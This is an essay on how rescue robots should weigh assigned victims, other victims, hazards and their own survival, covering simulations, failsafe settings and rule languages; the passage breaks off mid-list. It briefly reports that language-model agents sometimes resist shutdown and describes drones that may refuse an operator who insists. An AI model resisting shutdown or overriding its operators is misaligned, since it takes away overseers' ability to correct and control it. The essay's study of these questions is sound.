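The simulated world is a grid of 20 by 20 cells with one robot vehicle, five victims and a safe haven in the lower right corner. Five blocks of 4 by 4 cells are hazard zones, which stand for fire, smoke, flooding or unstable structures. The robot moves one cell at a time and can carry two people. It can save a victim only if it picks them up by their deadline of 45 time units. The user assigns the robot one victim, and it succeeds if it picks that person up in time and delivers them to the haven.

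All five robots start with the same plan for reaching the assigned victim. They differ in what can make them change it:

- The obedient robot, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call "amoral", never changes its plan. It drives through hazards and past other victims.
- The utilitarian robot picks up other victims on the way if this raises its score.
- The rule-following ("deontic") robot goes only for the assigned victim and stays out of hazard zones.
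- The utilitarian-deontic robot picks up others on the way and also stays out of hazard zones.
- The dutiful robot does the same, but only if it can still rescue the assigned victim afterwards.

The score, or utility, of a situation s is

U(s) = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Before each move, the utilitarian robot looks for waiting victims within five cells. It works out the situation s′ in which it has driven to and picked up one of them, v′. If U(s′) is higher than U(s), it adds this rescue to its plan and rebuilds the rest, normally by resuming the trip to the assigned victim.

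This test is easy to pass. If Sheila is five steps away over clear ground, picking her up gains 50 points and loses five for time, a net gain of 45. If two of those steps cross a hazard, each adding five units of delay and one point of exposure, the net gain is still 50 − 15 − 2 = 33. The robot will therefore divert to almost anyone nearby unless somebody's deadline expires during the detour.

The other two robots that help people on the way have stricter conditions:

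- Utilitarian-deontic: Allowed(s, v′) and U(s′) > U(s)
- Dutiful: Allowed(s, v′) and CanStillSucceed(s, v′) and U(s′) > U(s)

"Allowed" means that the extra victim is outside the hazard zones. "CanStillSucceed" means that the robot could divert to the extra victim and still reach the assigned one before the deadline. For example, if John is 20 steps away and has 35 units left, the robot can make a detour that adds ten steps, but not if he has only 25 left. The dutiful robot also makes at most one extra rescue per mission.

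### John, Sheila and Max

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues illustrate the rules with a grid map. The robot starts in the lower left, and John, its assigned victim, is in the upper left. Sheila and Max are elsewhere on the map, and hazards lie across the direct route to John.

The obedient robot takes the direct route to John. The utilitarian robot starts along the same route, but it notices Sheila and crosses more hazards to fetch her, so John's deadline expires. The utilitarian-deontic robot reaches Sheila by a clear route but also loses John. The rule-following robot drives around the hazards to John and helps nobody else.

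The dutiful robot finds that John would die if it detoured to Sheila, so it passes her and takes the clear route to him. Once John is aboard, the robot has kept its commitment and uses its one remaining place for Max. John and Max survive, but Sheila dies.

### What happened in 1,000 missions

Each robot ran on the same 1,000 randomly generated maps under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took one unit, like any other move, but still counted as breaking the rule. The table shows how often each robot rescued its assigned victim.

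| Robot | Hazards cause delay | Hazards cause no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 72.6% | 100% |
| Rule-following | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | relatively low | 50.7% |

When hazards caused delay, the rule-following robot rescued its assigned victim more often than the obedient robot, even though that rescue was the obedient robot's only goal. The obedient robot took the shorter route, where hazards slowed it down. A direct route of 20 cells, six of them in hazard zones, takes 50 time units, which is too long, while a clear route of 28 cells takes 28.

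That advantage came from the delay, not from the rule being right. In the earlier *R-HTN* experiments, a simulated drone lost 20 of its 38 energy points whenever it moved into, within or out of a hazard zone, and drones that steered around the zones reached about twice as many destinations as those that stopped at them. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested only hazards that drained energy in those experiments, so they could not separate the value of the rule from the effect of the energy loss. The newer study can, because it includes hazards that cause no delay. With those hazards, the obedient robot never failed, since even the longest trip on the grid, 38 steps, left it time to spare. The rule-following and dutiful robots lost about 19 percent of their assigned victims.

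Those victims were probably the ones inside the hazard zones. The five 16-cell zones cover a fifth of the grid if none overlap, and about 18 percent if they are placed at random. A randomly placed victim would be inside a zone about that often, and a robot that never enters a zone cannot reach anyone there. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not report how many failures involved victims inside zones, but the failure rate is close to the share of the grid the zones cover. In *R-HTN*, one reason the drones missed destinations was that a hazard zone covered them.

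If so, the rule harmed only people surrounded by fire or rising water. Keeping robots out of hazard zones makes sense when entering could make things worse for others, such as when a robot's motor might ignite gas, but much less sense when only the robot is at risk. The simulation treats both kinds of hazard alike, so the 19 points are weak evidence about any particular safety rule, but they suggest that designers should ask which victims a rule is likely to keep robots from reaching.

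Muñoz-Avila and colleagues write that the utilitarian robot pursued extra rescues even when these required entering hazardous regions. But its stated rule, like those of the other two robots that help people on the way, excludes any extra victim in a hazard zone. It may cross a fire to reach Sheila on the far side, but it will not stop for her if she is in the fire, unless she is the assigned victim. The study therefore never tests extra rescues inside hazard zones, which would conflict most with a hazard rule.

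### Did keeping the commitment save more people?

The utilitarian-deontic and dutiful robots followed the same hazard rule, but the dutiful one rescued its assigned victim 30 percentage points more often. This difference measures how well the robot followed its assignment, but not, by itself, how much good it did, because the assigned victim in each scenario was one of five victims with the same deadline, and nobody else in the simulation relied on the robot to reach that person.

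The total number of people rescued is a better measure. Without the delay, the dutiful robot saved an average of 1.540 people per mission and the utilitarian-deontic robot saved 1.361. Over 1,000 missions, the dutiful robot saved 811 assigned victims and 729 other people, while the utilitarian-deontic robot saved 507 assigned victims and 854 others. By leaving assigned victims, the utilitarian-deontic robot saved 125 more of the people it met on the way, but 304 fewer of those it had set out to rescue.

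Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute the 30-point gap to commitment, but some of it may come from reserving a place for the assigned victim. The dutiful robot stops after one extra rescue, so it always has a place free for that victim. The utilitarian-deontic robot's rule allows it to fill both places with people it meets on the way, and it would then have to drive to the haven and back before it could load anyone else. Testing a utilitarian-deontic robot limited to one extra rescue would show how much of the gap comes from reserving a place.

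The researchers also left out a robot that protects the assigned rescue and helps others but ignores the hazard rule. When hazards cause no delay, this robot should save every assigned victim, because it starts with enough time and never takes a detour that would use up that time. It would probably have beaten all five robots they included.

The dutiful condition has another problem if programmers implement it exactly as written. Suppose the robot cannot reach John in time. His rescue is already impossible, so "CanStillSucceed" is false whichever other victim the robot considers helping, and it refuses to help Sheila too. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say elsewhere, more sensibly, that the robot keeps its commitment only while the commitment is feasible. A real robot would need an explicit step that releases it from the assignment once the rescue is hopeless and tells the operator so.

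### Would looking further ahead change the choice?

The utilitarian robot did badly partly because it scores a detour only up to the moment it picks up the extra victim. If John dies ten units later, his death is not in the calculation. The robot also compares the detour with its present situation rather than with the real alternative, which is to carry on to John.

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) apply a utilitarian test to whole plans. A plan is permissible under this test only if it ends in a state at least as good as any other the robot could reach. The robot would therefore have to compare how the whole mission would end if it went to John with how it would end if it went to Sheila.

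The scores below use the study's formula for the end of the mission, before deductions for time or hazards. Each survivor adds 100 points and each death subtracts 100.

| Situation | John first | Sheila first |
|---|---|---|
| Max is not there | 0 | 0 |
| The robot can reach Max in time only after John | +100 | −100 |
| The robot can reach Max in time after either | +100 | +100 |

Without Max, the robot saves one person and loses one either way, so the choice depends on time and hazards. Sheila is close by, so fetching her and going home is probably the shorter mission. Looking further ahead would, if anything, confirm the detour rather than make the robot keep its commitment to John.

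With Max, the answer depends on whether the robot could still reach him after fetching Sheila, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do not say. If it could not, going to John first is better by 200 points, and a far-sighted utilitarian robot would do what the dutiful robot does. If it could, the two plans tie again and the utilitarian robot would choose the shorter one.

Foresight sometimes protects the assigned victim, but only by accident, because the formula gives no points for having promised to help. A designer who wants the assignment to count could add a bonus for the assigned victim. Even 20 points would settle most near-ties in John's favour, since they depend on small differences in time. The dutiful rule gives the assignment much more weight. Suppose the robot can save either John or two other people, but not all three. A far-sighted utilitarian robot scores 100 − 200 = −100 for saving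 John and 200 − 100 = +100 for saving the others, so it leaves him. The dutiful robot would stay with John however many others it found.

An ordinary rule against causing harm would not help John either. The do-no-harm principle that Krarup and colleagues formalise rules out a plan if one of its actions causes a bad outcome that still holds at the end. John dies because his time runs out, and none of the robot's actions causes his death. Any special claim he has on the robot must therefore come from the assignment itself.

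### What an assignment is worth

The best reason to honour an assignment, or any order, is that other people plan around it. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, note that when one member of a team commits to something, the others can plan without tracking everything that member does. A commander who has sent a robot to John may send the nearest crew to the other end of the building. If the robot then leaves to help someone else, John is worse off than if nobody had assigned him a robot, because a crew might have gone to him instead.

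The assignment may also reflect something the robot does not know. John may be the only person who can say where the others are, or a medic may already be on the way to Sheila. The simulation includes neither possibility, so it probably understates the value of keeping to an assignment.

One argument for helping Sheila is that the commander chose John before anyone knew about her, so the choice cannot have been a judgement that John mattered more. Someone may only have reported him first. Sheila's need is just as great, and a robot with room for two is passing within a few metres of her. These seem strong reasons to tell the commander about her at once, but weaker reasons for the robot to reassign itself.

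How firmly a robot should stick to its task also depends on how quickly conditions change. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) cites 1991 experiments by Kinny and Georgeff that compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their intentions, with "cautious" agents, which did so before every step. Bold agents did better in fairly static worlds, and cautious agents did better in fast-changing ones. The victims and hazards in the grid world apparently stay where they are, which makes it relatively easy for a robot there to keep its commitment. In a building where fire is spreading, the robot should check more often whether its assignment still makes sense.

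The dutiful robot's check before every move gives a definite yes or no only because the robot can calculate travel times and deadlines exactly. In rubble it would have to estimate them. Zhang and colleagues treat commitments as probabilistic guarantees that must hold in every environment the agent might be in, and let the agent adapt as it learns which one it faces. A commander could apply the same idea by setting a minimum acceptable chance of reaching John.

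Suppose a robot has a 90 percent chance of reaching its assigned victim if it goes straight to him and 75 percent if it stops to help another victim, Sheila, who has a 60 percent chance of surviving with its help and none without it. Stopping raises the expected number of survivors from 0.9 to 1.35. The robot would stop if it were required to keep at least a 70 percent chance of reaching its assigned victim, but not if the minimum were 80 percent. The commander should set that minimum before the robot goes in.

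### Asking the operator, or sending another robot

Nobody speaks in the grid world, so Sheila cannot tell the robot that she is only bruised and can wait, or that John has already climbed out. Each robot also changes its plan without telling anyone. Every report is correct, whereas a real robot might leave its assigned victim to follow a voice that turns out to be a radio. The assignment never changes during a mission, and there is no operator to consult.

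*The Ideal Rebellion* (Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, 2018) describes an older simulation in which robots discuss their objections with the operator. Five drones sprayed invasive plants on an operator's instructions. If the spray would also kill endangered plants, the drone told the operator why it objected and, where it could, suggested other targets. The operator then accepted the objection or insisted, and the drone could refuse even if the operator insisted.

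The operator's answers affected the outcome more than how readily the drones gave way. As the operator went from never insisting to always insisting, the share of each kind of plant that survived or died shifted by about 60 percentage points. Varying how readily the drones gave way shifted it by about 20 points, since this mattered only after an operator had insisted. Operators and drones both made weighted random choices, so the experiment cannot show whether a good explanation leads to better decisions. It suggests that when a robot can ask a person, its rule for overriding the answer may matter less than whether that person decides well.

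A robot on its way to John could ask the commander a short question. It could report Sheila's position, how long a detour would take and how much time John would have left, and keep moving towards him while it waits for an answer. The commander can then send someone else, which none of the five robots could do.

In a simulated multi-robot system built by Dimša and colleagues, finding a new victim never pulls a robot away from the person it is helping. A central supervisor treats each new victim as a task and auctions it among robots that are not already on a rescue. Robots bid higher the better suited they are to the task and the closer they are to it. If a robot gives up on guiding someone because they are making no progress, the supervisor puts that victim back on the list for other robots.

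Other designs allow more reshuffling. *HECTOR* (2026) adds newly found victims to the robots' existing plans with as little disruption as possible. In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), robots bid for victims, and each keeps checking that it still has the winning bid. A robot can lose a victim it has set out for only if another robot takes over through negotiation. This protects the most valuable part of a commitment, that some robot is going to the victim, while allowing the robot to change.

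A lone robot without a radio link has neither option. It should stop for Sheila if it can still reach John with a comfortable margin. If it can't, it should record where she is, tell her it has done so, and go on to John, because the people who sent it are probably counting on it. The hardest choice is between two strangers and one assigned victim. Leaving John could save more people, but that depends on the robot's guesses about three people's chances, and the commander may have made sure that nobody else is heading for him. A commander who would want the robot to switch should authorise it before the mission and specify how certain the robot has to be.

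## When should a robot risk its own loss?

A robot that stops for an unexpected victim uses battery charge it may need to get out. Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics rank a robot's survival last. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, the second requires it to obey orders, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In a recording on HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021), Asimov justifies the third law by saying that a robot is expensive, but adds that it must "cheerfully go into self-destruction" if a higher law requires it.

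Asimov's laws rank obedience above self-preservation, so a robot that followed them literally would destroy itself on a trivial order. Asimov explored a related difficulty in the 1942 story that introduced the laws. The robot in the story is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its third law, which requires it to protect itself. When someone casually orders it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, it circles the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance, and brings nothing back.

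Robin Murphy and Ohio State University engineer David Woods proposed a different third law, described in the university's *Want responsible robotics?*. Under their law, a robot should have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as control can pass smoothly between it and people. *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* gives the example of a Mars rover that stays back from a cliff unless its operators specifically order it to go over.

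Letting a robot protect itself automatically works well for reflexes such as braking at the edge of a stairwell. Braking does almost no harm to a victim, and an operator watching delayed video may not see the edge in time. Leaving a trapped person to save the robot is a harder decision because the person may die.

### What people lose when they lose a robot

The science journalist Greenemeier describes a mine rescue robot as expendable if there is another cave-in. The roboticist William "Red" Whittaker, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, argued that commanders who hesitate to risk human rescuers need not hesitate to risk a robot. A robot that turned back at every hazard would lose this advantage.

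A lost robot cannot search again, which matters most when nothing else can do its job. *Robotics Technology in Mine Disaster Reconnaissance, Rescue and Recovery* (Trevits, Patts and Luxbacher, 2018) described the V2, a tracked robot belonging to the US mine safety agency. At the time, it was the only robot in the country approved for use anywhere in an underground coal mine, so losing it could have left no such robot for the next mine emergency.

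A disabled robot can also block the way. The V2 weighs over 540 kilograms and is 74 centimetres wide, so rescuers could not easily drag it aside. At Pike River, the third robot must have got past the two disabled ones, since it went further than either. But in one of the narrow openings at the World Trade Center, a disabled robot could have blocked access to the void behind it.

Other robots may depend on a robot for communication, as one PackBot depended on another at Fukushima. The robot may also be a trapped person's only way to talk to anyone outside.

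Finally, people may go in to fetch a lost robot, especially if it holds recordings it has not sent. The incident commander can largely prevent this by deciding in advance that nobody will make a special trip for the robot, though rescuers may collect it if they are passing anyway.

If a robot is carrying someone, that person's survival may depend almost entirely on the robot's. *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian drones and artillery attack the robots that evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldiers. An army with several robots can send another if it loses an empty one on the way in, but a fire department that owns only one can't.

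### What robots do when the battery or the link fails

The usual automatic responses are to stop, retrace the route, return to the starting point or land. DJI (2025) describes them in the manual for its Matrice 400 drone. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* covers vehicles running its open-source control software. ArduPilot, which is also open-source, covers multirotor drones in *Battery Failsafe* and ground vehicles in *Failsafes*. Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* covers the four-legged robot Spot.

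| Machine and trigger | Automatic response | Can the operator cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matrice 400, only enough charge to return | Returns after a countdown | Yes |
| Matrice 400, only enough charge to descend | Lands | No, but the pilot can steer it and change its rate of descent |
| Matrice 400, loss of link | Returns, if the pilot chose this setting | Only once the link is back |
| PX4 drone, most failures | Holds its position briefly, then takes the action chosen in advance | Usually, by switching flight mode |
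| ArduPilot drone, low battery | Takes the action chosen in advance, such as returning or landing | Yes, by switching flight mode |
| ArduPilot ground vehicle, low battery | Does nothing by default | There is nothing to cancel |
| ArduPilot ground vehicle, loss of link | Stops, returns or retraces its route, as chosen in advance | Only once the link is back |
| Spot, loss of link | Sits down and powers off, or retraces its route if the operator enabled this | Not while the link is down |

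An operator can usually cancel a robot's response to a low battery until the charge is too low to leave a choice. The operator can't cancel a response to a lost link while the link is down, so in practice that decision is made before the mission. Once the Matrice 400 starts flying home after losing its signal, it keeps going even if the signal returns, unless the pilot intervenes. If two pilots share the drone, only the one whose controller has control of the aircraft can cancel the return, so an incident commander who wants the drone to stay has to persuade that pilot.

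According to ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, the normal failsafe responses for planes are meant to save the aircraft, while a more advanced set prioritizes safe operation within a defined airspace. The normal responses reverse Asimov's order by ranking the machine's survival above its last instruction. This is often sensible, but the software has no information about whether anyone on the ground is relying on the aircraft.

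### How each response can fail a victim

The robot in the stairwell case needs 22 percentage points of charge to get back. ArduPilot suggests 20 percent of capacity as a good point to trigger a drone's low-battery response. If the ground robot used the same trigger, it would turn back two points too late and run out of power in the corridor.

PX4 offers a better trigger, which compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to return plus a safety margin. But if nobody has entered the battery's capacity and the battery doesn't report its own remaining time, this trigger never fires and the operator gets no warning.

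A robot that stops stays near the victim but may block a doorway that rescuers need. Engineers changed the software of the Gemini-Scout, a smaller mine robot described by Trevits and colleagues, so that it powers down in high concentrations of methane. The shutdown lowers the risk of an explosion, which matters more than saving the robot, but it could cut off a nearby victim's only contact with the surface. If the robot began to withdraw at a lower methane concentration, with the shutdown as a backup, the operator would have time to tell the victim why it was leaving.

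When the radio has failed, a robot can still report a victim's location by retracing its route out. But rubble may have fallen across the route since the robot came in. Boston Dynamics warns that its robot Spot may keep trying to return until its battery runs low, or end up somewhere worse than where it started. The company also warns that a robot walking unsupervised can endanger people nearby, which would include a victim who has crawled into the corridor.

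A drone that returns home may take away a victim's light or radio connection. Its return path may also be unsuitable. In poor light, a Matrice 400 more than 50 metres from home may climb to a preset height, 100 metres by default, which makes sense over a city but not under a roof. It should brake if its sensors detect an obstacle it can't climb over, but the pilot must then take over and may have no signal.

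Landing may leave a drone's speaker within a survivor's reach, or it may put the drone in floodwater with unsent pictures. When several failures occur together, the PX4 autopilot takes the most severe of the chosen responses. If the operator has set the loss of one link to trigger a return and the loss of another to trigger a landing, the drone lands when both fail, even if it could have flown home.

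### The choice in expected lives

Suppose a robot has found a trapped man, and staying beside him would help a crew dig in the right place. The team estimates that staying would raise his chance of survival by 3 percentage points, which equals 0.03 expected lives saved. Staying would also raise the risk of losing the robot by 30 percentage points. The robot's later searches would save an expected 0.2 lives, or about one person for every five such robots kept in service.

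If g is the number of lives saved by staying, r the added risk of loss and V the number of lives that depend on the robot's survival, the robot should stay if

g > r × V

The expected loss from staying, r × V, is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 lives. This is twice the expected gain of 0.03, so the robot should leave. If there is a spare robot, it can do most of the later searches, so V includes only the additional lives the first robot would save. If V is then 0.05 lives, the expected loss falls to 0.015 and the robot should stay.

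| Situation | V | Expected loss | Gain from staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spare robot | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.03 | Leave |
| Spare robot | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 | Stay |
| Spare robot, but two people would go in to fetch the lost one | 0.11 | 0.033 | 0.03 | Leave |

The last row assumes that each of the two people has a 3 percent chance of dying, which adds 0.06 to V. The robot then has to abandon the man because of the trip the team would make afterwards. If the commander rules out that trip, staying is the better choice again.

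### Who could supply the numbers

No one person could make all the estimates needed to decide whether a robot should risk its own loss. A medical adviser or search leader is best placed to estimate how much the robot helps a victim. The operators can judge the added risk of losing the robot, and the commander knows what other searches are waiting and which robots are free.

Any estimate of a robot's chance of being lost, or of the lives it could save in later searches, is partly a guess. Teams at the World Trade Center lost one robot while searching eight voids, and TEPCO lost Quince on its sixth mission. Losses seem common, but these cases are far too few to give a reliable rate for a particular corridor. Some causes are also hard to foresee, such as the World Trade Center robot's antennas shorting against steel bars, which EHS Today reported. The value of later searches is even less certain.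 Robots found no survivors at the World Trade Center, Pike River or La Guaira, so an estimate of 0.2 lives looks optimistic.

The team can simplify the problem by comparing the two benefits instead of estimating each in lives. If staying raises the risk of losing the robot by 30 percentage points, the robot should leave only if its later work is worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times what it can do by staying. The commander can ask whether the robot has more than three equally promising jobs waiting that no other robot could do. A wrong decision also does less harm when the options are close in value. If V were 0.12 and the robot wrongly stayed, the expected loss would be 0.036 lives, which is 0.006 more than the expected benefit of staying.

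Researchers have studied the same trade-off for teams of robots. *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) maximises the expected number of places that a team visits while giving each robot a minimum chance of survival. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (Simon, Richley and colleagues, 2024) drops that minimum and lets one robot run far greater risks than another. Unequal risk seems right for machines, because they have no claim to equal treatment.

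Simon and colleagues assign each place a reward for visiting it and each passage a known probability that a robot survives it. Their program searches for plans in which the team cannot increase its expected reward without losing more robots on average, or reduce those losses without giving up expected reward, and a person chooses among them. Plans that favour reward tend to send robots to safer, more rewarding areas first and dangerous ones later. A rescue team could also leave dangerous areas until later, because a robot has less left to contribute as it finishes its other searches.

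A robot's chance of surviving a route is the product of its chances of surviving each passage. Suppose it must go through three passages to reach a room and has a 90 percent chance of surviving each one. Its chance of reaching the room is 0.9³, or 73 percent, and its chance of also getting back the same way is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If it can transmit from the room, the search succeeds as soon as it gets there. If the link is down, it must carry the information back, so its survival matters more. A robot that has stored a victim's location but has no signal should therefore take fewer risks than one that has already sent the location.

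Simon and colleagues assume that survival probabilities are known and stay the same throughout the mission, but a commander in a burning building can't expect either. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes an invented military mission in which conditions change on the way. A robot carrying a wounded soldier takes a detour that exceeds its risk threshold, and the commander then approves it because it serves the purpose of the mission. Without a working communication link, the robot would need a second, higher limit that the commander had authorised beforehand.

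People should also control how much weight the software gives to the robot's survival, especially if the software uses a language model. *SurvAIval* (2026) reports that agents built on such models sometimes resist being shut down.

### Saving a robot or a human

Mamak's *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* considers whether a robot's moral status could ever justify saving it instead of a person. The answer depends partly on why a robot might matter morally. If people should treat robots well only to preserve their own humanity, as Kant thought about animals, humans come first. If moral status depends on qualities such as sentience, a robot with human-like qualities might deserve equal treatment. Mamak notes that the philosopher Robert Sparrow has defended giving priority to robots that surpass humans. Some environmental ethics also give humans no automatic priority.

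None of this justifies saving one of today's rescue robots at a victim's expense, and Mamak argues that the law already settles the matter. In Poland, a person can go to prison for up to three years for failing to help someone in immediate danger when they could have helped without risking death or serious injury to themselves or another person. Danger to property is no excuse. Mamak gives the example of a witness whose expensive coat is the only thing that could put out the flames on a burning person. The witness must use the coat, and by the same reasoning must sacrifice a robot to save someone.

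Mamak worries that people may hesitate to sacrifice a robot to save humans. He cites a 2019 study by Nijssen and colleagues, who found that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot for a group of humans if they attributed feelings to it. He therefore recommends making humanoid robots easy to tell apart from humans. Most rescue robots look like machines, but an expressive one such as Survivor Buddy might comfort victims and also make its crew more reluctant to sacrifice it.

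One objection to Mamak's choice is that it leaves out the people the robot could save later. In the example without a spare, the team withdraws the robot because more people are likely to live, not because of the robot's own worth. Polish law might sometimes allow this, since its exemption covers danger to "another person". An operator could argue that losing the robot would endanger others trapped in the same building. The argument is much weaker for victims of a future disaster, who may never exist.

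A commander should draw a similar distinction when estimating V. Searches still to be done at the site should count in full, because a replacement robot may not arrive in time. Searches in future disasters should count for much less, since the agency can usually buy or borrow another robot before then.

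## How can priorities among commands be built into software?

Once people have decided which demands matter most, engineers have to build those priorities into the robot's software. They can give each source of commands a fixed rank, write rules with exceptions, or describe the priorities in words to a language model that plans the robot's actions.

### Fixed ranks and command multiplexers

A command multiplexer is a small program that sits between the robot's motors and everything that can send them commands. Many times a second, it passes on the command from the highest-ranked active input and discards the rest. A common example is twist_mux, which is for robots that use the open-source framework ROS (Robot Operating System). Engineers give each input a priority number and a timeout. If an input sends nothing for longer than its timeout, the program treats it as inactive and uses the highest-ranked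 input that is still active.

Engineers can also add a lock that blocks every input below a chosen priority. An emergency stop can use such a lock, but engineers often also wire the stop to the motors' power supply so that it works even if the software crashes.

In the stairwell case, the operator has ordered the robot down a corridor, a trapped woman has asked it to stay, and the protocol requires withdrawal when the gas reaches 10 percent. A multiplexer for this robot might have these inputs, with invented priorities:

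| Input | Priority | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Blocks everything else | From the press of a button until someone resets it |
| Gas withdrawal | 90 | When the gas is at 10 percent or more |
| Operator's joystick | 70 | While commands arrive, with a timeout of half a second |
| Automatic return | 40 | Always |

At 8 percent gas, the joystick has control and the robot drives on past the woman. At 10 percent, gas withdrawal takes over and the robot backs out, whatever the operator does with the joystick. If the radio fails before the gas reaches 10 percent, the joystick times out and the robot returns by itself. An engineer can work this out from the table before the mission.

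The woman's plea has no line in the table, so it has no effect. Engineers could add an input that holds the robot near a voice, but no fixed rank would make the robot stop for her only briefly. If the new input ranked below automatic return, it would never get control, because automatic return is always active. If it ranked above, a robot without a radio link would stay until the gas reached the limit or the battery ran down. Engineers would also need a timer that ends the hold after, say, two minutes.

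The length of a timeout also matters. Suppose a robot moves at half a metre per second and its motors follow the last command until it times out. With a half-second timeout, the robot travels another 25 centimetres, but with a five-second timeout it travels 2.5 metres, which could take it over the edge of a staircase. But if the timeout is very short, a weak radio link may make control switch back and forth between the operator and the automatic return.

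Commands can also stop arriving for more than one reason. The operator might let go of the joystick to listen to the woman. If the joystick then sends "speed zero", the robot stays put, but if it sends nothing, the robot starts driving home half a second later.

Even an emergency stop can be unsafe. If someone presses it when the gas reading is 10 percent, the robot can't withdraw as the protocol requires. The stop should probably still rank first, because that person may have seen a hand under the tracks, but the screen should warn them that the robot is standing in gas.

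Some conflicts can be resolved by sharing control instead of giving one side priority. On the tracked rescue robot that Gianni, Nardi and colleagues describe in *MIOM*, the operator can steer while the robot adjusts the small movable tracks it uses for climbing, or the robot can steer while the operator adjusts them. The operator can also correct the robot's map of passable ground, for example by marking a weak floor, so that the robot plans a different route and nobody has to overrule it.

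Ten trained operators tried this robot in a collapsed hospital in Italy, with dummies as victims. They often pressed the stop button and forced the robot to drive slowly. Gianni and colleagues took this as a sign that the operators did not yet trust the robot to drive itself.

### Strict ranking or weighted scores

A multiplexer ranks demands strictly, so a small gain on a higher-ranked demand outweighs any loss on a lower one. The alternative is to score each option on each demand, multiply the scores by weights and add them up, much as the utilitarian robot in the grid simulation did.

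The two methods can lead to different choices. In this invented example, a score of 1 means the option fully meets the demand and 0 means the option doesn't meet it at all. The weights are 0.4 for the protocol, 0.3 for the order and 0.3 for the plea.

| Gas level | Option | Protocol | Order | Plea | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Drive on at once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 8% | Question the woman for a minute, then drive on | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
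| 10% | Withdraw | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10% | Stay and view the stairwell with a zoom camera | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |

If the robot strictly ranks protocol above order and order above plea, it drives on when the gas reading is 8 percent and withdraws at 10 percent. With weighted scores, it questions the woman at 8 percent, which is a better use of the time left before the gas reaches the limit. But at 10 percent it stays, because the plea and the half-completed order together score higher than the gas limit.

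Engineers can prevent this by giving the protocol more weight than all the other demands combined. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, withdrawing scores 0.60 and staying 0.30. Questioning the woman still wins at 8 percent. This protection fails if the protocol score allows partial compliance. If the software counts staying at just over the limit as 0.7 compliance, staying scores 0.72 and wins again.

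A safer design first removes every option that breaks a hard limit, then uses weights to choose among the rest. The gas limit then overrides every other priority, as it would at the top of a strict ranking, but the robot can still accept a short delay for a good reason. People still have to choose the weights, and an agency would find it hard to explain to an inquiry why a victim's plea had a weight of 0.2.

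Weighted scores can also come close to a tie, as they did for Asimov's robot circling the pool. Slight changes in sensor readings could then make the robot switch back and forth between options. Engineers can reduce this by making the robot stick with its current choice unless another option is clearly better.

### Rules with "when", "then" and "unless"

Written rules can refer to events and conditions that a list of inputs leaves out. Researchers designed the SLEEC language, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, so that lawyers, doctors and ethicists can write a robot's rules with engineers. Each rule specifies how the robot must respond to an event, sometimes within a time limit. An "unless" clause adds an exception, which can have its own response.

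The order of a rule's exceptions sets their priority, because the last one that applies prevails. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026), a care robot opens the curtains when its user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the undressed user is also highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway.

Priorities between separate rules are harder to see. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give two rules for another care robot. When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not agree. In that case, it must not call for four minutes.

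Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The robot cannot obey both the smoke rule, which requires a call by the third minute, and the refusal, which forbids one until the fourth.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that if the alarm sounds after the refusal, the robot always has at least a minute in which to call. But if the alarm sounded 90 seconds before the refusal and the robot has not called yet, it has only 30 seconds left, and the ban covers all of them. An exception for smoke would solve this problem too, and it seems easier to justify, since someone who refuses help after a fall has not refused it in a fire. In their account of the working robot, a smoke alarm does override the refusal, but the revised rule does not include that exception.

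The floor rule also fails when a person is unconscious, because they cannot agree to a call and the robot would not get help for the person who needs it most. The revised rule forbids a call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. To follow it, the robot needs a new way to check whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether there is an answer.

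Disaster robots could easily have similar clashes. Here are two invented rules for a firefighting drone:

- when PersonSeen then not ReturnHome within 5 minutes
- when BatteryCritical then ReturnHome within 1 minute

If the battery becomes critical two minutes after the drone sees someone, one rule requires the drone to return by the third minute, while the other forbids it to return before the fifth. The right fix depends on whether another drone can take over, which neither rule covers.

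### How LEGOS-SLEEC finds faulty rules

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds such faults automatically. The tool translates the rules into formal logic and searches for a sequence of events that would expose a problem. If it finds a clash, it shows the events on a timeline and highlights the clauses responsible.

The stairwell might have these invented rules:

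- Order rule: when ForwardOrdered then GoForward within 20 seconds
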